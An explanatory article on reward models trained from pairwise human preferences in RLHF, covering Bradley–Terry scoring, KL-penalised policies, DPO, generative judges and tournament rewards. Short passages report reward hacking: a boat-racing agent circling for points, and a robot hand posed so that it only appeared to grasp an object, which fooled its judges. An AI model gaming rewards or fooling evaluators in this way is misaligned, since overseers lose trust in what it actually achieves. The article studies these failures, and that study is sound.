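# Reward models trained on pairwise human judgements, for goals that are hard to specify

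## What is a reward model, and which goals need one?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which outputs people prefer. AI developers use its predictions to train another model, usually a language model, towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or writing an original story. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it on simulated robots and video games in the 2010s and applied it to text around 2020. Companies now routinely use it to train chatbots.

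### The policy and its reward

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It generates text by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities and adding it to the end. Developers first train the model to predict text that people have written, much of it from the internet. This makes the model fluent, but accurate prediction is a poor measure of quality, because a model that has learned to predict bad writing will also produce it.

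In reinforcement learning, the system being trained tries something and receives a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the system a policy because it acts as a rule for what to do in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus any text the model has produced so far, and the policy is the model itself, which gives each possible output a probability. The algorithm uses only the reward, even if it doesn't match what the developer intended, so the result depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

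### Goals that a program can check, and goals that it can't

Sometimes a few lines of code can supply the reward. If the task is a sum, a program compares the model's answer with the right one. If the task is to write a function, the program runs unit tests, which feed the function some inputs and check the outputs. This is called a verifiable reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to this sort of training, advises making tasks checkable whenever possible. A program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is hard to game as long as it measures what the developer wants. The guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

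It is easy to choose a measure that misses the goal, even in a game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The game counted the points correctly, but they didn't measure how well the agent raced.

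A program could check whether the boat crossed the finish line, but a good backflip is harder to specify. Most people can tell a good one from a bad one at a glance, but few could say how, let alone define the difference in terms of joint angles. Researchers at OpenAI wrote a formula for a simulated one-legged robot that multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height, with smaller terms for joint effort and backward drift. They spent two hours on it, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The robot did flip, but much less elegantly than one that learned from human choices. The formula has no term for elegance, and it isn't clear what such a term would contain.

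Writing is even harder to score with a formula. The standard formula for judging summaries has been ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with human choices between two summaries. The two agreed about 57% of the time on output from ordinary models. On output from the researchers' better models, agreement fell to about 50%, the rate expected by chance, so ROUGE was least useful on the best summaries. For an original story, this approach would be nearly self-defeating, because more overlap with an existing text means less originality. An essay with a new insight has no reference text to compare it with.

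Some alternatives to the formula don't need a reward model. One is to have people demonstrate the behaviour and train the system to copy them. This fails when people can recognise a good result but can't produce one, as with a one-legged backflip or, for most people, a good short story. Another is to have a person reward each attempt, but reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts, which is too much for a person to watch.

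### Backflips, 2017

The solution was to collect a modest number of human judgements, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions in place of further judgements. The idea had existed for years in small settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, made it work with large neural networks. Later systems keep the paper's basic design.

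People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked closer to the goal. They could also call a tie or decline to compare. A neural network learned to assign rewards that would account for their choices, and the agent trained on those predicted rewards while people continued to compare new clips of its behaviour. The researchers trained several copies of the reward network and favoured showing people the pairs on which the copies' predictions differed most.

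Training the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience over the same period, so the reward model replaced a human judge for nearly all of it. The researchers chose between the clips themselves in that experiment. For other tasks they hired contractors, who were given a description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per choice.

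A backflip has no official score, so people can only judge it by watching. To test their method more rigorously, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that do have a score and hid it from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. Results were weaker on Atari games, where the agent improved on most games with 5,500 comparisons but never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

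In another case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the people judging the clips approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see. But rewards learned this way generally track what looks right to the people judging, and for a goal like insight there may be no comparable fix.

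### Summaries, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to writing. They used Reddit posts that included short summaries by the people who wrote them. As a baseline, they trained a model to imitate those summaries. But training by imitation doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to reproduce the bad summaries along with the good.

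The team collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries and trained models on them. Then they asked people to choose between a model's summary and the one the post's author had written. People chose the summary from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) 61% of the time. They chose the summary from a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate the summaries that posters had written, 43% of the time. So, at least on this task, learning from comparisons improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did.

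Labellers preferred the models' summaries partly because they were longer. The labellers liked longer summaries, and the models came to write close to the maximum length allowed. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that correcting for length reduced the rate at which labellers preferred the larger model's summaries (6.7 billion parameters) to the human-written ones from 70% to 65%. The human-written summaries also weren't especially strong, since they came from people summarising their own Reddit posts. The researchers didn't test spending the same budget on high-quality examples for a model to imitate, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparisons are a better use of money for human labour. The models could also summarise news articles without any training on news summaries, which suggests that they had learned something more general than how to summarise Reddit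 posts.

### The three stages

Training in the summary experiment follows much the same outline as training a chatbot or a story-writing model. It starts with a language model that can already do the task passably, in this case one that had learned to imitate the Reddit summaries.

To collect comparisons, the researchers gather several summaries of a post and show them two at a time to a labeller, who picks the better one. In the 2020 work, the summaries came from the current policy, the model it started as, the original human-written summaries and various baselines. The prompt, the two texts and the labeller's choice make up a preference pair. About 80 contractors did this work, after training and with regular feedback from the researchers. Summaries are among the easiest kinds of writing to judge, but labellers and researchers still made the same choice only 77% of the time, and two researchers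 agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Next, the researchers build the reward model from a copy of the starting language model, adding a new output layer so that it produces a single score for a whole text instead of probabilities for the next token. Training on the preference pairs raises the chosen summary's score relative to the rejected one's, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that one summary is preferred to the other. The training data doesn't include reasons for the choices, so the model has to infer patterns from the texts themselves, and it can learn to reward length as well as accuracy. Once trained, it can score summaries that no person has read.

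In the last stage, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the reinforcement learning algorithm uses the score to adjust the policy. OpenAI repeated this a million times, or roughly fifteen scored summaries for each human comparison. In an ordinary video game, the environment supplies the reward and the rules stay fixed. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model as taking over that role, except that developers learn the reward from people and can change it. The developers also subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. This keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model has seen, where its scores are meaningful.

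The stages can then repeat, with new comparisons of the improved policy's output. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

OpenAI acknowledged that the method can optimise for a notion of good behaviour that people already hold, but that none of its stages supplies one. The team thought this notion was fairly straightforward for summaries, but expected goals on which people disagree, which surely include creative writing, to need much more care.

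### Beside verifiable rewards in 2026

A developer whose tasks all have checkable answers can do without a learned reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the language model Mellum 2's use of verifiable rewards alone to its training data, which had checkable answers throughout, so a learned reward model would have added noise. Developers of general-purpose models mostly need both verifiable rewards and a reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for instance, describes reinforcement learning that uses verifiers for tasks such as logic and code, and a reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks that no verifier covers.

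The boundary between the two is less clear than the unit-test example suggests, because a language model can also check answers. In the same project, one checked answers to science and mathematics questions and did slightly better than the standard answer-matching software. A goal counts as checkable if it has a definite right answer, no matter what does the checking.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) describes a main training stage that uses verifiable rewards across many kinds of task, followed by long software-engineering tasks and then RLHF to improve instruction following and conversation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes using both kinds of reward together, with each sample sent to whichever verifier or reward model fits it.

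After that joint stage, NVIDIA trains specialist copies of the larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super. It calls these copies teachers, and then trains a single student to match their token probabilities. The alignment teacher specialises in conversation and human preferences, and learns mainly through RLHF with newly collected preference data. Its reward comes from a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reward model compares each of the teacher's responses with a fixed response from another company's model.

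In the first round of merging, 35% of the prompts go to the teacher for agentic tasks (long jobs in which the model uses tools), 25% to the reasoning teacher, 20% to the alignment teacher and 15% to a teacher for using tools on images. The second round concentrates on chat quality and vision, which had improved more slowly, and the alignment teacher's share rises to 30%, the largest. Shares of prompts are only a rough guide to influence, but by that measure preference rewards account for well under half of this last phase of training. Most of the rest goes to teachers whose own rewards came from checkable results. NVIDIA also defines the alignment teacher's aim broadly, as good conversation that fits human preferences. The reward includes originality or insight only to the extent that the people making the choices favoured it.

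## How do pairwise choices become a numerical reward?

Reinforcement learning requires a number for every output, but a preference pair records only which of two outputs a person chose. To get numbers from these choices, developers assume that each output has a hidden score and that people usually, but not always, choose the output with the higher score. They then search for the scores that best account for the choices people made.

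### A formula from tournaments

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the standard version of this assumption in 1929 to rate players from tournament results. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). Each player has a positive strength, and A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A player with three times the opponent's strength therefore wins three games out of four.

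Reward models use the logarithm of the strength, which can be any number, positive or negative. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model scores one story 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first story 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

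A reward model computes a score from the words of the prompt and the output, so it can score text that nobody has judged. This matters because nearly all of a policy's outputs are new, so there are no past judgements from which to estimate a separate score for each one, the way statisticians estimate each tournament player's strength from that player's games.

### The loss

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, meaning that they adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is easier to work with, and a minus sign turns the task into minimising a loss. For one preference pair, the loss is:

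loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The two stories from earlier scored 2.0 and 1.0, so the model gave a probability of 0.73 to the judge choosing the first. If the judge did choose it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge chose the second, which had a probability of 0.27, the loss is 1.31. The loss is larger when the model is more confident in the wrong story, and is just over 5 when the story the judge rejected scores 5 points higher.

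Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the choice the judge didn't make. In the example, that probability is 0.27 if the judge chose the first story and 0.73 if the judge chose the second, so pairs that the model already predicts well hardly change the model.

A single choice doesn't show how much better the winner was, but many choices together produce a meaningful gap between the rewards. If three quarters of judges choose A over B, the pushes to widen and narrow the gap balance when the model predicts 75%, which happens when A's reward is about 1.1 higher than B's. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one output over the other, which isn't quite the same as how much better it is. If two stories are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly everyone may prefer the clean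 copy, and the formula will give the two very different rewards.

When judges are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, so no finite gap minimizes it. This is one way a reward model can overfit, meaning that it fits its training examples but does worse on new ones. Lambert reports that developers usually train on the data only once to limit overfitting.

Developers can also ask labellers how strongly they prefer the winner. Meta did this for its Llama 2 models and subtracted a margin from the score difference before applying σ, so that a strongly preferred output needed a larger score gap over the loser. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Most developers still reduce the data to a winner and a loser.

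### Why only differences carry meaning

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions or the loss. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare only outputs for the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ in this way imply the same preferences.

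A score of 2.0 doesn't by itself mean that a story is good, and a sonnet that scores 2.0 isn't necessarily better than an essay that scores 1.0. The size of the units does matter, because doubling every score would turn a difference of 1 into 2 and raise the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response from 73% to 88%. Only the zero point is arbitrary, and developers can put it where they like. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, OpenAI shifted the scores so that responses written by its labellers averaged zero.

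### The network and InstructGPT's rankings

A language model represents each token, in the context of the text so far, as a long list of numbers. The output layer of a scalar reward model turns this list into a single score by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results. Developers usually apply the layer at the last token, because only that token's list is computed from the whole text. During training, the network scores the preferred and rejected texts separately, and only the loss compares the two scores, so the finished model can score a text on its own.

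For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) changed how people supplied the comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they had labellers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four responses gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. A labeller who judged four separate pairs would read eight responses but supply only four comparisons.

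Each of the nine responses appears in eight of these pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses. The model then had to process each response only once, and its predictions on new comparisons became much more accurate. The averaging also stops a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with 6.

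The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labellers' choices and tested them on other labellers' choices. The models correctly predicted 72% of choices by labellers in the training data and 70% of choices by the others. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice did.

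The Plackett–Luce model handles a ranking without splitting it into pairs. It treats the ranking as a series of choices in which a judge picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. The chance of picking a response at each step is proportional to its strength. With only two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

### What the policy maximises

Once the reward model is ready, the developers train the policy to maximise its average score minus the KL penalty. Write π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model, which is the model the policy started from. The objective is:

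average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here y is an output the policy generated for a given prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's outputs. If training has made an output ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is 2.3, so the penalty for that output is 2.3β. β sets how much extra score is needed to offset a given amount of drift.

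This objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible output, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Combining the two parts of the objective under one logarithm shows why this policy is the best. The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the divergence between the policy and the distribution in the formula. Z doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the policy matches the formula.

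Suppose the reference model can write only two stories. It writes story A 10% of the time and story B 90% of the time, and their scores are 2.0 and 1.0. With β at 1, the best policy writes A 23% of the time. This rises to 86% with β at 0.25 and 99.96% with β at 0.1. A one-point difference in score, which represents a 73% preference among judges, can therefore make the policy almost certain to write A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that with no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring output, so the minority who preferred another output never get it.

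The solution also multiplies by the reference model's probability, so an output that the reference model almost never writes needs a higher score to become common. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, and all other outputs share the same score. To make up half of the policy's output, it must score 13.8β higher than the others, which is about 1.4 points if β is 0.1 and nearly 14 points if β is 1. A strong penalty thus holds back unusual outputs even when the reward model scores them well.

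The arbitrary zero point does no harm in training. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies Z and each term in it by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change.

Developers can't generate text directly from the formula, because Z is a sum over every possible output. They approximate the solution with reinforcement learning instead. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. The researchers also mixed in some of the original training on ordinary text, because the policy had become worse at some standard language tasks. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

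### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train without a separate reward model. The solution gives the best policy for any reward, so one can also rearrange it to give the reward for which a policy is best: r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Z is the same for both outputs in a preference pair, so it cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. With this difference put in, the Bradley–Terry loss contains only the probabilities of the policy and the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on this loss. If the policy has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser, then with β at 0.1 the implied difference in reward is 0.14, and the implied chance that a judge prefers the winner is 53%. Training gives the most weight to pairs whose implied rewards are in the wrong order. In experiments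 on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO and was much simpler to run.

In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and gets no feedback on the new outputs the policy generates as it changes. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theoretical result that such methods need data covering everything a policy might generate, while reinforcement learning needs data covering only what the best policy would generate. Online DPO is a compromise in which the current policy generates new pairs during training and a judge labels them. The judge is usually another model, so training again relies on a learned model of preferences.

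### Reward models that write before they judge

A generative reward model, unlike a scalar one, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) describes two designs. In the pairwise design, the model reads both outputs together and names the better one. In the pointwise design, it reasons about and scores each output separately, and the output with the higher score counts as preferred.

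Preference pairs include the right verdict but no example reasoning, so developers often train the judge by reinforcement learning too. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to pick which of two research papers had more citations. The judge wrote several assessments of each pair, and each assessment received a reward of 1 if its verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then made an assessment more likely if its reward was above the average for that pair. Because the reward depended only on the verdict, a poor argument that ended in the right answer got the same reward as a good one.

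NVIDIA's judge, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then gives the pair a ranking from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). In training, it loses reward in proportion to the distance between each of these numbers and the one in the human data, so the training signal reflects how strongly people prefer one response to the other. NVIDIA also trains the judge on both orders of the responses, because language models can favour a response for its position in the prompt.

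One way to get a reward from such a judge, described in *Reward Auditor* (2025), is to take the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the token for its verdict, such as "A", so that a more confident verdict gives a higher reward. Online DPO uses the verdict directly, without converting it to a number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had a policy write two stories for each prompt and a judge compare them in both orders. They discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out, and otherwise trained on the winner and loser. They found that training with a more accurate judge often produced a worse policy.

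### Tournament rewards

Developers can also turn verdicts into numbers by holding a small tournament. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of outputs, and the judge compares every output with every other. An output's reward is its win rate, the number of wins divided by the number of opponents. Tong and colleagues used this method to train a model that proposes research ideas. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. For four outputs with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.37:

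| Output | Wins | Reward (win rate) | After GRPO's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, with the strongest effect on A and D. The average win rate is always 0.5, because every win for one output is a loss for another. Four brilliant stories therefore receive the same set of rewards as four dull ones. The policy can still improve, since each update favours its better attempts and the next group comes from the updated policy. But because the average reward stays fixed, developers can't use it to track progress, as they could with a scalar reward model, and have to measure improvement some other way.

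The main argument for tournaments is that separate scores become hard to tell apart. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy's outputs grow more alike as it improves, until a judge that scores them one at a time puts them all in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When the researchers had a judge score the same outputs repeatedly, its scores for a single output varied about as much as scores across the group. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, so it magnifies these random differences until they look like differences in quality.

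Comparing outputs side by side can reveal differences that separate scores miss, but a judge that still can't tell the outputs apart will choose almost at random, and each choice will still produce a winner and a loser. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested LLM judges on picking the best of four responses. Comparing all the pairs did worse than scoring each response separately, with a recovery rate (the paper's measure of how well the judge's picks did) of 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1-mini, and 69% against 80% in a smaller trial with GPT-5. The test didn't involve training a policy, and the judges had no special training, but the results suggest that the benefit of comparison depends on the judge and the task.

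Full tournaments also require many comparisons, with 6 for four outputs and 120 for 16. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes comparing every pair, despite the extra computation, to get a better signal. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA arranged the 16 responses in a ring and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons, each run in both orders. A response's basic reward was the average of the helpfulness scores from its two comparisons. NVIDIA also adjusted the reward to favour shorter responses within the group, because the policy had begun to write much longer reasoning.

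Zhang and colleagues preferred a knockout tournament. They compare every output with a reference output to get a rough order, then pair the strongest with the weakest so that good outputs don't eliminate one another early. This takes about 30 comparisons for 16 outputs, and they found it nearly as accurate as comparing every pair. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge chooses winners from small groups over several rounds. The paper reports using 21 calls to the judge instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, with a better final result.

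Win rates can mislead when outputs face different opponents, because an output that wins every comparison may have faced only weak ones. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new output with three already finished ones and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results, so that beating a strong output counts for more than beating a weak one.

### What the scores recover

Bradley–Terry scores, whether from a network or a tournament, rest on the assumption that one number per output can account for people's choices. This assumption is strong because ten outputs make 45 pairs, each of which could have its own preference probability, but the formula has to produce all 45 from nine independent score differences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when the assumption holds and what preference learning recovers when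 it doesn't.

The formula fits if each output can be given a positive number, its strength, so that for every pair, the odds that a judge prefers one output to the other equal the ratio of their strengths. This means that odds must multiply. If people prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C just as often, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair. The odds for A over C must then be 9 to 1, so people must prefer A to C 90% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of strengths fits, even though everyone could agree that the order is A, B, C. The formula fits even worse if people tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

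Pukdee and colleagues also connect the condition to how people collect the data. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winner is drawn from one source and the loser is drawn independently from another. The researchers prove that a Bradley–Terry score can always represent such data. The score is the logarithm of a ratio, the output's probability under the winning source divided by its probability under the losing one. They also prove a converse, that any preferences that fit the formula could have come from such a process.

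Developers can use this result to check whether the formula suits their data. If they produce each winner by editing the loser, the two aren't independent, and the formula may not fit. The result also means that if the winning source happens to write longer stories, length will raise the score, whether or not anyone cared about it.

When no scores fit exactly, training finds the closest fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it minimises the average divergence between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the example with 75%, 75% and 60%, if all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores predict 62% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 73% for A over C. The scores rank A, B and C in the right order, but all three probabilities are wrong. If the comparison of A with C is ten times as common as the others,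 the predictions change to 56%, 56% and 62%. The reward therefore depends on how often developers ask about each pair, even when people's preferences stay the same.

More data doesn't eliminate this kind of error. The researchers generated artificial preferences, some that fitted the formula and some that didn't, and trained models on up to 131,072 pairs. When the preferences fitted the formula, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8. When they didn't, it fell from 10.2 to 6.6 and would have levelled off above zero however many pairs the researchers added.

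Even when the formula fits, developers need enough comparisons to learn the scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower limit on the accuracy of the learned order, based on margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the difference between the true scores of its two outputs. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the model puts the outputs in the right order, so close pairs require more precise estimates.

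Connectivity concerns which outputs people compare. If labellers compare adventure stories only with adventure stories and ghost stories only with ghost stories, adding 10 points to every ghost story's score wouldn't contradict any of their choices, so the data can't show how the two kinds rank against each other. A neural network can apply some of what it learns about one kind to the other, so the definition for networks is more general. For each pair of scoring functions that disagree about the outputs the developers care about, it measures how much of the disagreement would show up in the collected comparisons. Connectivity is the lowest value over all such pairs of functions.

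The shortfall in accuracy is at most a term inversely proportional to connectivity and to the square of the margin. For typical models, this term is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. Halving connectivity would therefore require about four times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee, and halving the margins would require about sixteen times as many. These are worst-case figures, and a real model may need far fewer comparisons. In the researchers' artificial data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity didn't ensure good accuracy, and improving it didn't help when margins were too small.

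They also tried the idea on real preferences. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. They measured margins using the learned scores because the true scores are unknown.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
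| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, which reveal little about how people rank general answers. SHP had smaller margins than either but much better connectivity, and the model trained on it did better. UltraFeedback had the largest margins and good connectivity, and the model trained on it did best, though UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule. Another reward model also supplied the test labels, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

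Developers can compute connectivity from their data and choose comparisons that resemble the outputs they will later score. They have less control over margins, because most readers may find two competent stories nearly equal. A reward model then needs many comparisons to learn which story readers slightly prefer.

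## Why ask people to compare, and not to score or write down criteria?

A choice between two outputs gives a developer at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and the judge has to read both texts to make it. Scoring each text from 1 to 10 could give more than three bits per score, and a list of criteria could also explain what made one text better. Comparison is worth using only if people do it so much more easily or consistently that this makes up for the lost information.

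One reason to ask people for comparisons is that comparing takes less skill than the alternatives. An editor may know within a page which of two stories to publish, but be unable to write either story or give a reason that would also decide the next pair. The contractors who judged robot clips for Christiano and colleagues needed only a few seconds per choice.

Comparison also doesn't need a shared scale. Suppose a strict judge gives two stories 4 and 5, and a lenient judge gives two other stories 7 and 8. A reward model trained on the pooled scores learns that the lenient judge's worse story is better than the strict judge's better one, although nobody compared them. If each judge says only which story of their own pair is better, it doesn't matter how strict they are or whether they grow harsher over an afternoon. Developers can partly correct ratings by subtracting each judge's average,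 but this works only if each judge rates many texts and nobody gets an unusually good batch.

### Thurstone's law and the marking of essays

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone built a theory of measurement on such choices in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that an item makes an impression of a certain strength each time a person considers it. The strength varies from one occasion to the next around an average, following the normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. People therefore choose consistently between items whose averages are far apart, and waver between items whose averages are close. In the simplest version of the law, all impressions vary independently and by the same amount:

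P(A preferred to B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / (σ√2))

Here s is an item's average strength, σ is the standard deviation of a single impression, and Φ turns a difference into a probability using the normal curve. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, A's average is about 0.95σ higher than B's. The Bradley–Terry formula replaces the normal curve with a logistic one and makes very similar predictions.

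Thurstone also used the method on qualities that have no physical unit. In another 1927 study, he showed 266 students pairs of offences from a list of 19 and asked which offence in each pair was more serious. He then worked out a scale of seriousness from their choices. The students didn't have to rate how serious each offence was or define seriousness.

Exam researchers in Britain took up the idea in the 1990s, and schools now use it to mark work that is hard to score, such as essays. Teachers see two essays at a time and pick the better one, and software fits a score to each essay. Researchers measure how much chance affects the scores with a reliability coefficient, which is 0 if the differences between scores are all noise and 1 if none of them are. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covers 49 such assessments. Each piece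 of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Since every comparison involves two pieces, marking 100 essays with a reliability of 0.90 takes at least 1,300 comparisons.

These figures show that a panel can produce a stable ranking without agreeing on criteria first, but not that a single choice is reliable. Preference datasets usually contain only one or a few judgements of each output, so a reward model has to compensate by pooling what it learns from thousands of different texts. A panel can also be highly reliable while measuring the wrong thing, as it would be if all the teachers favoured neat handwriting.

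### Ratings and choices for the same responses

Most datasets contain either ratings or choices, so when a reward model trained on one kind beats a model trained on the other, the cause may be the texts and not the method. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both for the same responses. Annotators working for NVIDIA read a prompt and two responses, and rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

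The ratings and the choices mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparison picked up differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to record. Another 7.4% of samples showed no overall preference despite different scores, probably because annotators disagreed about which response was better.

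*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found much more conflict. Preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with direct comparisons 60% of the time, for both human and AI judges. People tended to give higher ratings to denser responses, but favoured accuracy when they saw two responses side by side. NVIDIA's annotators had rated both responses just before choosing between them, which may have made their answers more consistent.

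Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two responses.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices alone | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
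| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

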